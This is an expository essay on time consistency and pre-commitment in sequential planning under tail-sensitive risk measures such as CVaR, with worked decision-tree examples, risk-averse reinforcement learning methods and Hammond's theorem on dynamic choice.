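# Time consistency and pre-commitment in planning under tail-sensitive objectives

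## Objectives that weight the worst outcomes

A multi-step plan is time-consistent if an agent that judges it best at the start still judges it best at every later point the plan reaches, by the criterion the agent applies at that point. An agent that cares only about its average result can always find a best plan that is time-consistent, but an agent that gives extra weight to its worst results often cannot. It may carry out half of a plan and then prefer to drop the rest, even though it anticipated everything that has happened. One remedy is pre-commitment, in which the agent makes arrangements in advance to ensure that it will carry out the original plan, whatever it later prefers.

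A tail-sensitive objective ranks plans by giving extra weight to the worst part of the distribution of outcomes. In *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk*, Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib (2026) name finance, healthcare planning and safety-critical operations as fields where rare bad outcomes often matter at least as much as the average. Several such objectives are in common use, and an agent's ability to stick to its plans depends on which one it adopts.

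### Policies and the totals they produce

A decision tree represents a choice made in stages. It has choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch; chance nodes, where each branch has a known probability; and end points, each with a payoff. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its end point.

A Markov decision process (MDP) extends the idea to problems that may run for many steps. At each step the process is in some state, and the agent takes an action and receives a reward. The process then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted. In a tree that gives rewards only at its end points, the return is the final payoff.

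A policy specifies what an agent will do in every situation that may arise. Once the agent has settled on a policy, only chance affects the total return, so each policy has a probability distribution of total returns. Mirzanejad and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can either invest in protection and then proceed cautiously, or skip the protection and proceed aggressively. The protected policy returns a total of 20 with probability 0.99 and −110 with probability 0.01. The unprotected policy returns 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. The unprotected policy has the higher average return, 26 against 18.7, but its risk of catastrophe is ten times as high.

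To choose between two such distributions, the agent needs a risk measure, which is a rule that turns each distribution into a single number. A static objective applies the risk measure once, to the total outcome as seen from the start, while a nested objective measures risk again at every step. With a static objective, choosing a policy amounts to choosing among the distributions that the available policies can produce.

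### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Write Z for the total payoff and F(z) for the probability that Z is z or less. The value-at-risk at level α is the α-quantile of Z:

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which F(z) ≥ α.

At α = 0.1, the protected policy has a value-at-risk of 20 and the unprotected policy has a value-at-risk of −100. Value-at-risk at this level is the upper edge of the worst tenth of cases, and it does not measure how bad the outcomes below that edge are. If the protected policy's rare disaster caused a loss of 1,100 instead of 110, its value-at-risk would still be 20.

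Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, fills the gap by averaging over the tail. CVaR at level α is the average outcome in the worst share α of cases. For a continuous distribution this is the average of the outcomes below the value-at-risk, which is how Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, first introduce it. With a handful of discrete outcomes that recipe goes wrong. The only outcome of the protected policy below 20 is −110, but −110 has a probability of just 0.01 and so fills only a tenth of the tail. The other nine-tenths must come from the outcome 20:

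CVaR_0.1 = (0.01 × (−110) + 0.09 × 20) / 0.1 = 7.

The unprotected policy's tail consists entirely of the outcome −100, so its CVaR is −100. An agent that maximises CVaR at this level therefore buys the protection. If the disaster outcome were −1,100, the protected policy's CVaR would fall from 7 to −92.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, worked out the treatment of discrete distributions, which matter in practice because so many models rest on a finite list of scenarios. A formula that covers every case, and that does most of the work in later algorithms, is

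CVaR_α(Z) = max over b of { b − E[(b − Z)⁺] / α },

where (b − Z)⁺ is the shortfall of Z below b, or zero if there is none. One can read b as a target. The agent gets credit for the target and pays a penalty, at the rate 1/α, for its expected shortfall below it. A low target earns little credit, while a high one brings a shortfall in too many cases. As Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, note, the maximum falls at b = VaR_α(Z). For the protected policy that means b = 20, an expected shortfall of 0.01 × 130 = 1.3, and a value of 20 − 13 = 7, as before. Solving the one problem thus delivers both quantities, and Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, built their method for choosing portfolios on this.

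The level α sets the degree of caution. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives CVaR as the ordinary average at α = 1 and the worst case at α = 0. Between these values, CVaR never decreases as α increases.

CVaR has largely displaced value-at-risk in the theoretical literature, partly because value-at-risk can make a diversified portfolio look riskier. For example, two independent loans might each lose 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise lose nothing. At α = 0.05, either loan alone has a value-at-risk of 0, because its chance of default is below the threshold. A portfolio with half of each has a 7.84 per cent chance of at least one default, so its value-at-risk is −50, worse than that of either loan alone. CVaR instead improves from −80 for a single loan to about −52 for the portfolio. CVaR is a coherent risk measure, which means it satisfies a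 short list of axioms, one of which rules out the penalty for diversifying that value-at-risk produces here.

Sensitivity to the far tail can also be a drawback. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show that placing an arbitrarily small probability on a sufficiently extreme outcome can change CVaR by any amount, while value-at-risk hardly changes. A planner who worries about disasters wants this sensitivity, but it means that a CVaR estimate from limited data may depend on one or two observations.

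CVaR also goes by other names, chiefly average value-at-risk and expected shortfall. Shapiro and Li, like many writers in operations research, work with costs, so the bad tail is the upper one and the maximum over b becomes a minimum. The word "conditional" is misleading, and *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) warns against confusing CVaR, which applies to a single random variable, with the conditional risk mappings that nested models use at each step.

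### Mixtures, the entropic measure and the worst case

CVaR treats every case inside the tail alike and gives no weight to anything outside it. Mirzanejad and colleagues object that this is too pessimistic for many uses, and too crude. Spectral risk measures relax it. They sort the outcomes from worst to best and take a weighted average, with weights that never increase along the way:

SRM_φ(Z) = ∫₀¹ φ(u) q(u) du,

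where q(u) is the u-quantile of Z and the weights φ(u) integrate to 1. CVaR is the case in which φ equals 1/α up to u = α and zero beyond. Moghimi and Ku use the fact that every spectral measure is also a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. The simplest useful mixture is half the average (CVaR at level 1) and half CVaR_0.1. It gives the protected policy 12.85 and the unprotected one −37.

A smoother example has weights φ(u) = 2(1 − u), which decline linearly from 2 at the worst outcome to 0 at the best. Its value equals the expected worse result of two draws from the distribution. For their two policies, Mirzanejad and colleagues get 17.4 with protection and 13.4 without. This ranks the policies in the same order as CVaR does, but by a far smaller margin.

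The entropic risk measure comes from a different tradition. It is the sure amount worth as much as the gamble to an agent with the exponential utility function u(x) = −exp(−λx):

ERM_λ(Z) = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λZ)].

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states it in this form for payoffs, where λ > 0 measures aversion to risk. Making an outcome one unit worse multiplies its weight inside the expectation by e^λ, so a rare disaster can outweigh everything else when λ is large. The measure approaches the average as λ shrinks towards zero and the worst case as λ grows.

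The most extreme tail-sensitive objective is the worst case, which is the lowest payoff with nonzero probability, no matter how small that probability is.

All these measures are law-invariant, which means they depend only on the probability distribution of outcomes and not on which events lead to which outcome. They are also translation-invariant, which means that adding a sure payment of c to any gamble raises its value by c.

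### Weight by rank and weight by size

An agent can be very cautious without using a spectral measure. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, values a gamble by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. If the utility function falls steeply as outcomes get worse, the agent will give up a lot of average payoff to avoid disasters. An agent that maximises the entropic measure ERM_λ is an example. It maximises expected exponential utility, because taking a logarithm and rescaling does not change which gamble ranks highest.

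Expected utility weights a bad outcome by its size, whereas CVaR and the other spectral measures weight it by its rank, which depends on what else might have happened. For example, in a gamble that pays −2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.09 and 2 with probability 0.9, the outcome 1 makes up nine-tenths of the tail at α = 0.1. If the 2 is replaced by 0, the outcome 1 becomes the best one, the tail consists of −2 and some of the zeros, and raising the 1 to 1000 would not change CVaR. The outcome 1 contributes 0.09 × u(1) to expected utility in both gambles.

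The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the underlying assumption separability, meaning that the contribution of an outcome in one state of the world does not depend on the outcomes in the others. People's choices do not always satisfy it. The best-known test is the Allais paradox, which uses a lottery with a hundred tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. The second choice is the same except that both options pay nothing on those 66 tickets. People tend to take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. No utility function over money yields both preferences, because within each choice the two options pay the same on the 66 tickets, so those tickets cancel out of the comparison.

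The half-and-half mixture of average and CVaR_0.1 produces this pattern of choices. In the first choice, it values the sure $2,400 at 2,400 and the gamble at 2,284.50. In the second, it values the chance of $2,500 at 412.50 and the chance of $2,400 at 408. The gamble in the first choice has a single losing ticket, which falls in the worst tenth of outcomes and lowers their average. In the second choice, about two-thirds of the tickets lose under either option, so one more losing ticket doesn't change the worst tenth. Philosophical theories such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility build on the same idea. In her theory, an outcome has the same utility in every gamble, but its contribution to a gamble's value depends partly on the other possible outcomes.

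### A small tree

Gagne and Dayan devised a two-stage problem small enough to work by hand. With one change, it runs as follows.

At the first node, A, the agent chooses between a sure payoff of 0.3 and a gamble. The gamble pays 2 and ends with probability 0.9, and leads to a second choice node, B, with probability 0.1. At B the agent can go right, which pays 0 for certain, or left, which pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

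The sure payoff here is 0.3, changed from −4 in Gagne and Dayan's version, where it was lower than any outcome of the gamble. Whether a sure 0.3 is better than the gamble depends on what the agent will do at B.

There are three policies to compare. If the agent gambles and would go right at B, it gets 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. If it gambles and would go left at B, it gets −2 with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and 2 with probability 0.9. The sure option pays 0.3 whatever happens. Seen from A, the measures rank them like this:

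| Policy | Average | VaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Entropic, λ = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, then right at B | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 1.51 | 0 |
| Gamble, then left at B | 1.87 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.47 | −2 |
| Sure payoff | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For an agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1, the best policy is to gamble at A and go left at B. Its value is (0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the sure payoff and 0 for gambling at A and going right at B. Gagne and Dayan report the same values for the two gambling policies.

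A cautious agent at A plans to risk −2 at B when it could have 0, because CVaR at A is the average over the worst tenth of cases. The gamble pays 2 nine times in ten, so the worst tenth consists of exactly the cases in which the agent lands at B. Going right yields 0 in all of these cases, while going left yields 1 in nine out of ten of them and −2 in the rest, which averages 0.7. Because the worst tenth includes every outcome at B, the agent at A in effect compares the two actions there by their plain averages. It may not still want to go left when it reaches B.

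The other columns show that the preferred action depends on the measure. The entropic measure at λ = 1 narrowly favours going right at B, because it gives a large weight to an outcome as low as −2. With λ = 10 the agent would take the sure 0.3, which beats 0.23 for going right and −1.54 for going left. An agent that considers only the worst case also takes the 0.3.

### Four kinds of agent

What an agent does after A may differ from the policy that was best at A. This distinction goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which considers a person deciding how to spread consumption over time. Strotz asked whether this person, if free to reconsider, would keep to his plan even when all his expectations came true. He left out risk because it would "only clutter up the analysis", and attributed the inconsistency to the way people discount the future.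 His classification of the responses does not depend on that cause. *Who Are I* (2021) matches his three types to the naive, precommitted and sophisticated agents in the current literature, and *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) sorts the same types by whether the agent is aware of the problem and whether it can bind itself.

A naive agent, Strotz's "spendthrift", re-plans at each point with the same rule and does not foresee that it will do so again. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. Strotz called this the strategy of consistent planning. A precommitted agent carries out the policy that was best at the start, regardless of what enforces it. In the tree, this agent gambles and goes left at B.

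Philosophers later added the resolute agent, which keeps to its original policy by resolve alone. McClennen defended resolute choice at book length, and in *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990) he addressed the objection that agents can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. The meaning of "resolute" has since shifted, and Mirzanejad and colleagues apply it to any planning that uses a risk measure once, at the root of the tree. This usage describes how the policy is computed but does not explain why an agent at B would follow it.

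## Why re-planning overturns a tail-sensitive plan

An agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.1 in the small tree gambles at A and plans to go left at B, a policy it values at 0.7. If it reaches B and re-plans with the same rule, it goes right instead. Going left has a one-in-ten chance of −2, so the worst tenth of cases consists entirely of that outcome and the CVaR is −2. Going right has a CVaR of 0.

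The naive agent ends up gambling and then going right, a policy it valued at 0 when it stood at A. That is less than both the 0.7 it planned for and the sure 0.3 it turned down. By the criterion it used at A, it has followed the worst of the three policies, although each of its two choices was the best one by the criterion it applied at the time.

### How the tail changes on the way to B

Seen from A, the −2 makes up only a tenth of the tail. Once the agent is at B, the branch that pays 2 has dropped out, and the worst tenth of what remains contains nothing but the −2. Keeping the level at 0.1 therefore means applying a much stricter standard at B. As Gagne and Dayan point out, the agent would have to raise its level from 0.1 to 1 on arriving at B to reach the same verdict as at A. At a level β of 0.1 or more, it values going left at B at

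(0.1 × (−2) + (β − 0.1) × 1) / β = 1 − 0.3/β.

This is 0.7 at β = 1 and −2 at β = 0.1. The agent keeps to its plan at any level above 0.3.

The reversal can also occur when the level of CVaR differs from the probability of reaching B. Suppose the gamble leads to B with probability p and pays 2 otherwise. If p is greater than 0.1, the worst tenth of all cases is the worst 0.1/p of the cases at B, so the agent at A in effect compares the actions at B with β = 0.1/p. For any p below one third, it prefers going left at B, while an agent already at B prefers right regardless of p. For p above one third, both prefer right.

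CVaR computed at the start gives equal weight to all the cases in a branch that lies wholly inside the tail, and no weight to any case in a branch that lies wholly outside it. The initial plan weights bad outcomes more heavily than good ones only within a branch that straddles the edge of the tail. When the agent re-plans after entering a branch, it applies CVaR to that branch alone, so it gives weight only to the worst cases there.

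Gagne and Dayan simulated the effect in a larger problem. An agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves left or right. Leaving the grid on the right gives a reward of 3, leaving on the left gives −2, and falling off the bottom gives −15. Every move risks a slip to the row below, and the risk is twice as high for moves to the right. With CVaR at level 0.18, the precommitted agent heads right from every square, even in the bottom row. The agent that re-plans at level 0.18 also sets out to the right, but it turns back towards the left exit after slipping to a lower row.

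### Changing a plan for a good reason

Changing a plan can be sensible when the model behind it was wrong. Suppose the agent discovered at B that going left fails with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. The average payoff of going left would then be −0.2, and an agent at A with the corrected probabilities would also have preferred right at B. The agent should therefore change its plan even under the original criterion.

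The agent reverses its plan even though its model was right. At B it learns that the gamble has not paid 2, but its policy already specified going left in that event. Learning this gives an agent that maximises its average payoff no reason to rank left and right differently, but it matters to an agent that maximises CVaR because the missed branch helped determine which outcomes counted as the tail.

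### Consistent evaluations and consistent policies

Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, distinguish two strands of research on time consistency. The first is about policies, and whether an agent will carry out its plan. The second is about evaluations, and whether the values that a risk measure assigns to the same gamble at different times are consistent with each other.

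Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call a system of evaluations dynamically consistent if, whenever one gamble is worth at least as much as another in every situation that can arise at a later stage, it is also worth at least as much at earlier stages. CVaR at a fixed level violates this condition in the tree. After the first chance event, gambling and going right is worth at least as much as gambling and going left, both if the gamble pays off (2 against 2) and at B (0 against −2). But at A it is worth less (0 against 0.7).

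Weaker conditions are available. Roorda and Schumacher (2005), in *Time Consistency Conditions for Acceptability Measures*, compare three, for measures that count a gamble as acceptable if its value is zero or more:

- Conditional consistency, the weakest, concerns a bet that takes effect only if the agent reaches a certain node. The bet must be acceptable at the start exactly when it is acceptable at that node.
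- Sequential consistency requires, in effect, that the value of a gamble lies between the lowest and the highest value it can have one step later.
- Dynamic consistency, the strongest, requires that two gambles with equal values in every situation one step later have equal values now. Roorda and Schumacher show that this is equivalent to a "tower law", under which one can replace everything that follows a node by its value at that node without changing the value at the start.

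CVaR at level 0.1 fails all three, as one bet shows. If the agent reaches B, the bet loses 1 with probability 0.05 and wins 1 with probability 0.95. Otherwise it pays nothing. At B, the worst tenth of outcomes is half losses and half wins, so the bet is worth 0. It is also worth 0 in the other branch. At A, the loss has probability 0.005 and zeros fill the rest of the worst tenth, so the bet is worth −0.05. The bet is therefore acceptable at B but unacceptable at A, and its value at A lies outside the range of its later values. Its value at A also differs from that of a bet that never pays anything, although the two bets have the same values one step later.

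This time the agent is more cautious at A than at B, whereas in the choice between left and right it was more cautious at B. The reversal comes from the payoffs in the other branch. In the tree, that branch pays 2, so the tail consists entirely of outcomes from B. In the bet, it pays 0, which pushes the wins out of the tail.

Inconsistent evaluations need not lead to inconsistent choices. With p above one third, the agent's valuations still shift between A and B, but it prefers right at both nodes. Gagne and Dayan also fitted CVaR to the choices of 792 people in a task with two successive decisions. The task was too simple to separate the fixed-level version of CVaR from the versions that avoid the inconsistency, so they gave equivalent results.

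### The criterion for later stages

Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis of dynamic programming, is that after the first decision of an optimal policy, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the resulting situation. Shapiro and Pichler observe that this does not specify what "optimal" means at the later stages. To define a time-consistent policy, they first specify a criterion for each later stage. This criterion may depend on earlier events but not on the agent's own decisions.

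The plan to go left at B is inconsistent if the criterion at B is CVaR at level 0.1, but consistent if it is the plain average. One can make many plans count as consistent by choosing a convenient criterion afterwards, so the definition is useful only when there is an independent reason for the later criterion. The obvious reason to use level 0.1 at B is that the agent's attitude to risk has not changed. The reason to use the average is that the agent is then still solving the problem it set out to solve at A.

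Rudloff and colleagues report the objection that carrying on the original problem may produce a criterion that makes no economic sense at the later stage. A cautious agent would have to ignore risk altogether at B because of a payoff it can no longer get. They also cite Shapiro's 2009 reading of time consistency, under which a decision should not depend on scenarios the agent knows cannot happen. Philosophers call this requirement consequentialism. The naive agent satisfies it at B and breaks its plan. To keep the plan in trees of this kind, the agent would have to remember how likely it was to reach B, because the level it needs there is 1 for p = 0.1 and 0.5 for p = 0.2.

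### Ties, and cases without a reversal

Even when an agent's evaluations are dynamically consistent, it can end up with a plan it will want to change if several plans tie for best. Shapiro and Pichler give an example with the worst-case objective, restated here in payoffs. The agent faces two equally likely branches. In the good one it can choose any payoff between −2 and −1, and in the bad one any payoff between −8 and −4. The best possible worst case is −4, whatever the agent does in the good branch. A plan to take −2 in the good branch and −4 in the bad one is therefore optimal at the start, but an agent that reaches the good branch will prefer −1.

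Shapiro and Pichler prove that if the evaluations are dynamically consistent and only one policy is optimal, that policy is time-consistent. If several policies are optimal, at least one is time-consistent under mild conditions. All of them are if the evaluations are also strictly monotone, meaning that raising the payoff in any event with positive probability raises the value.

CVaR is not strictly monotone either, because improving outcomes outside the tail does not change it. If the winning branch of the tree offered a choice between 2 and 1.5, the plan to gamble and go left at B would be worth 0.7 at A whichever was chosen. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) shows that several policies in an MDP can share the best CVaR, and gives an algorithm that finds the one with the highest average. Another remedy is to give the average some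 weight in the objective, which makes the objective strictly monotone.

Neither remedy prevents the reversal at B. Under the half-and-half mixture of average and CVaR, gambling and then going left scores 1.285 at A, while gambling and then going right scores 0.9. At B, left scores −0.65 and right scores 0, so the preferred choice switches to right.

Some objectives never produce a reversal. The average and the worst case, the two extremes of CVaR, are both time-consistent, except that ties can cause a reversal under the worst case. Expected utility is also time-consistent, and therefore so is the entropic measure. For an agent that uses CVaR, the structure of the problem can also prevent a reversal. The agent has nothing to reverse if all its choices come before the first chance event, or if nothing random happens before its last choice. It also won't reverse if one action at the later node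 is at least as likely as every other to exceed any given payoff, because that action is then best, or tied for best, from both the earlier and the later point of view.

### Learning algorithms that re-plan in every state

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error. A standard program estimates the average return that follows each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. Because a distributional program estimates the whole distribution of returns, it is easy to make it cautious by having it pick, in every state, the action with the best CVaR at some fixed level. Moghimi and Ku credit Dabney and colleagues with introducing this use of risk measures in action selection in 2018.

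*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a naive version, in which the program trains to maximise the average and applies CVaR only when it acts. Its estimates then describe what would happen if it kept maximising the average, which it will not do. In the tree, such a program learns in training to go left at B, where left has the higher average. It therefore calculates a CVaR of 0.7 for the gamble and takes it, but goes right if it reaches B, as the naive agent does.

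The paper's remedy is to use the CVaR rule during training as well, so that the estimates match the program's later behaviour. In its experiment, this raised CVaR at level 0.05 from −39 to −32, while the mean stayed at −32. In the tree, a program trained this way would learn that it goes right at B, value the gamble at 0 and take the sure 0.3, as a sophisticated agent would.

It still misses the policy worth 0.7, and the problem is general. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows that learning with this rule can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR. The program ranks actions by the tail of the returns from the current state, whereas a static objective depends on the tail as seen from the start. A nested objective applies CVaR to the risk-adjusted value of the next step, but the program applies it to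 the full distribution of remaining returns. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that existing methods of this family cannot guarantee even an improvement in the risk measure.

Lim and Malik proposed a modified learning rule, but Moghimi and Ku note that it addresses the special case where some policy that looks only at the current state is optimal for static CVaR. Most later work augments the state with a record of past rewards and optimises the static objective directly. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that a method of this type can get within a chosen margin of the best static CVaR. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) makes such learning easier by giving the program informative feedback at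 every step instead of only at the end.

It is less clear how much the fixed-level rule reduces performance in practice. Moghimi and Ku compared it with their own method, which tracks past rewards. In a simulated trading task at level 0.5, the fixed-level program reached a CVaR of 0.14 and theirs reached 0.27. At level 0.2, the fixed-level program did slightly better on its own target, −0.17 against −0.21, but its average return was lower, 0.40 against 0.56. In a simulated lunar landing with wind, the fixed-level program had the lower CVaR at both levels, but results varied so much between training runs that this is weak evidence for either method.

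### The cost of planning one way and acting another

Rudloff and colleagues measure the damage by applying the agent's initial objective twice, to the policy it planned and to the policy it actually carries out by re-planning at every stage. Their sub-optimality gap is

gap = (planned value − implemented value) / planned value.

In their example, an investor has a wealth of 1 and two periods to invest it. A safe asset keeps its value, while a risky one doubles or halves in value with equal probability, independently in each period. The investor maximises half the average final wealth plus half the CVaR at level 0.05. The four possible scenarios are equally likely, so CVaR is the final wealth in the worst one.

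The best plan puts half the money in the risky asset. If the asset doubles, the investor has 1.5 and puts everything in the risky asset for the second period, ending with 3 or 0.75. If the asset halves, the investor has 0.75 and keeps it safe. The average final wealth is 1.3125 and the worst case is 0.75, so the plan is worth 1.03125.

After a good first period, however, the investor re-plans. Putting everything in the risky asset now has an average of 1.875 and a worst case of 0.75, so it is worth 1.3125, less than the 1.5 from the safe asset. The investor therefore abandons the risky half of the plan and ends with 1.5 or 0.75, depending only on the first period. By the initial objective this is worth 0.9375, a gap of 9.09 per cent from the original plan. It is also worth less than holding the safe asset throughout, which would have been worth 1, so the investor does worse than the safe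 option it passed over, as the naive agent in the tree did.

Here the reversal occurs in the good branch. When making the plan, the investor could ignore risk there because even the worse outcome, 0.75, was no lower than what they would have after a bad first period.

Rudloff and colleagues repeated the calculation for different weights on CVaR and for up to ten periods. Some of their gaps are:

| Weight on CVaR | 2 periods | 5 periods | 10 periods |
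|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.60% | 0.63% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 9.09% | 29.24% | 28.12% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 10.81% | 67.58% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 63.09% |

With no weight on CVaR, the gap is always zero because the investor maximises the average. In this example, the gap is also zero when CVaR has all the weight, because the investor never buys the risky asset and so has no plan to abandon. High CVaR weights give a zero gap over two periods for the same reason, but the gap appears once a longer horizon makes it worthwhile to plan on taking risks. An agent that cares only about CVaR can still reverse its plan, as happens in the tree.

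The percentages depend on the zero point of the payoff scale. In the tree the gap is 100 per cent, since the planned value is 0.7 and the implemented value is 0. Adding 10 to every payoff would cut the gap to about 6.5 per cent without changing any choice, so the absolute difference of 0.7 is safer to compare across problems. Both the percentage and the absolute difference are measured by the agent's initial objective, and by the criterion the agent applies at B, going right is no loss. Rudloff and colleagues defend the initial standard on practical grounds. The investor chose its first portfolio assuming it would follow the rest of the plan, and if it will not, that first choice may already be a mistake. They then proposed a time-consistent objective, as Boda and Filar had done in a different form in 2006.

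## Which objectives can be planned consistently

The average and expected utility never give an agent a reason to reverse its plan, and the worst case does so only when plans tie. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that few other objectives can join them. According to his theorem, an agent must be maximising expected utility if its choices satisfy three premises in every decision tree:

- Dynamic consistency: at each node it reaches, the agent does what its best initial plan prescribes.
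- Consequentialism: a choice depends only on what can still happen, so an agent that faces the same options at the end of two different trees chooses the same way in both.
- Reduction: a gamble in several stages is worth the same as the one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities.

### The proof

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, give a compact version of the theorem. They combine dynamic consistency and reduction into one condition, which requires the agent to have a single ranking of one-stage gambles and, in every tree, to carry out a policy whose final distribution of payoffs ranks highest. They also assume that the ranking is continuous and favours a gamble with better chances of exceeding any given payoff.

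The proof compares two decision trees built from any three gambles p, q and r and any probability a above zero. In the first tree, the agent chooses between p and q. In the second, it reaches this choice with probability a and otherwise receives r. By consequentialism, it chooses the same way in both trees.

In the first tree, it is willing to take p exactly when p ranks at least as high as q. In the second tree, a plan to take p produces the mixture ap + (1 − a)r, and a plan to take q produces aq + (1 − a)r. The agent is therefore willing to take p exactly when the first mixture ranks at least as high as the second. Since the two choices must agree,

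p ≽ q exactly when ap + (1 − a)r ≽ aq + (1 − a)r,

where ≽ means "ranks at least as high as". This is the independence axiom. Mixing two options with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not change their order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already proved that a continuous ranking with this property amounts to expected utility for some utility function, which completes the argument.

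The small tree has the same form as the second tree in the proof. Let p be going right at B (0 for certain), q be going left, r be the sure 2 in the winning branch, and a = 0.1. CVaR at level 0.1 is 0 for p and −2 for q, so it ranks p above q. But it is 0 for the mixture with p and 0.7 for the mixture with q, so it ranks the mixture with q higher. CVaR therefore violates independence, and an agent that uses it must break one of the three premises in this tree.

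The worst case allows consistent planning without being a form of expected utility, but it isn't a counterexample because it isn't continuous. Continuity requires that if a sure 1 beats a sure 0, and a sure 0 beats a sure −2, then a gamble between 1 and −2 also beats the sure 0 once the chance of −2 is small enough. Under the worst case, the sure 0 beats the gamble as long as −2 is possible. The worst case also satisfies independence only in part, because mixing two gambles with something worse than either makes them tie, and these ties can upset a worst-case plan.

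### Giving up one premise

An agent that keeps an objective such as CVaR has to give up at least one premise of Hammond's argument. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (Wakker, 1997) sorts the responses to Hammond by the premise they reject.

The most common response, according to Wakker, is to reject consequentialism, as Mark Machina and Edward McClennen do. Their agent goes left at B because it originally planned to, and that plan depended on the 2 it might have won. Machina argues that consequentialism assumes what is in dispute. Under an objective like CVaR, the value of an outcome in one branch depends partly on what happens in the others, but consequentialism requires the agent to ignore the other branches once they have closed. In Machina's view, a risk the agent has already borne without harm can still be relevant.

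In Machina's example, which Wakker retells, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is equally happy for either to have it, but would rather toss a coin than choose herself. The coin favours Abigail, and Benjamin asks for another toss. The mother now has the same options as before the first toss, so a consequentialist mother would have to agree. Most people would expect her to refuse because Benjamin has had his chance. Gul and Lantto accept Machina's general argument, but they suspect that this example depends on fairness and so has less bearing on choice under risk. Fairness does not constrain an agent at B, who owes nothing to anyone in the branch that paid 2.

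Rejecting consequentialism also has a practical drawback. Wakker notes that today's choice may then depend on everything that might have happened in the past but didn't. Machina answers that an agent can ignore distant events whose influence has faded.

Edi Karni and Zvi Safra give up dynamic consistency instead. Their agent accepts that it would go right at B and plans accordingly, as Strotz's sophisticated agent does, so it takes the sure 0.3 in the tree.

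Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii and Ben Polak give up reduction. Gambling and then going left is then no longer equivalent to a single lottery over −2, 1 and 2, so its value need not be 0.7. The agent can first value B and then treat that value as a payoff. With CVaR at both steps, B and the gamble are both worth 0, so this agent also takes the 0.3. One reason to care about the stages is that people may prefer to learn their fate earlier or later, even if they can do nothing with the information. Sarin and Wakker (1998) quote the economist David Kreps on this point in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*.

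### Weaker premises

A milder version of consequentialism might allow CVaR. Gul and Lantto considered several. One applies when an agent reaches a later node where its options are a subset of the gambles available at the start and include one that was optimal then. The agent must still find that gamble optimal. Machina's reasons for letting the past affect choices are weak here, because the agent still has its best option and has gained no new ones.

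Dynamic programming requires, at a minimum, that the best choice at one node doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do at another. Gul and Lantto illustrate this with a commuter who finds two plans equally good. One is to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, and the other is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. This condition implies that a plan to drive if it rains and walk if it is sunny is just as good.

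Given dynamic consistency, reduction and their technical assumptions, Gul and Lantto prove that both conditions are equivalent to betweenness, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two gambles to value any random mixture of them the same as either one. Betweenness is weaker than independence, but CVaR still violates it. At level 0.1, CVaR gives the bet from the previous section, which loses 1 with probability 0.05 and wins 1 otherwise, the same value as a sure 0. If a fair coin flip decides between the bet and the sure 0, the overall probability of losing 1 is 0.025. The rest of the worst tenth of outcomes is zeros, so the mixture has a CVaR of −0.25 rather than 0.

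Sarin and Wakker relax reduction. The agent works backwards through the tree, replacing each node with its value, and the value of the whole plan need only come from the same family of models as the values at the single steps. Even then, an agent with a rank-dependent model, such as the half-and-half mixture of average and CVaR, can depart from expected utility only at the last chance event. In the tree, an agent with the mixture would have to average over the first event and could be cautious only about what happens after B.

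Sarin and Wakker found more scope for consistent planning in the multiple-priors model, in which an agent considers several probability distributions and judges each plan by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. The agent can use this model at every stage as it works backwards if its overall set of distributions contains every combination of the probabilities it considers possible at the separate nodes.

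### Calculating a value step by step

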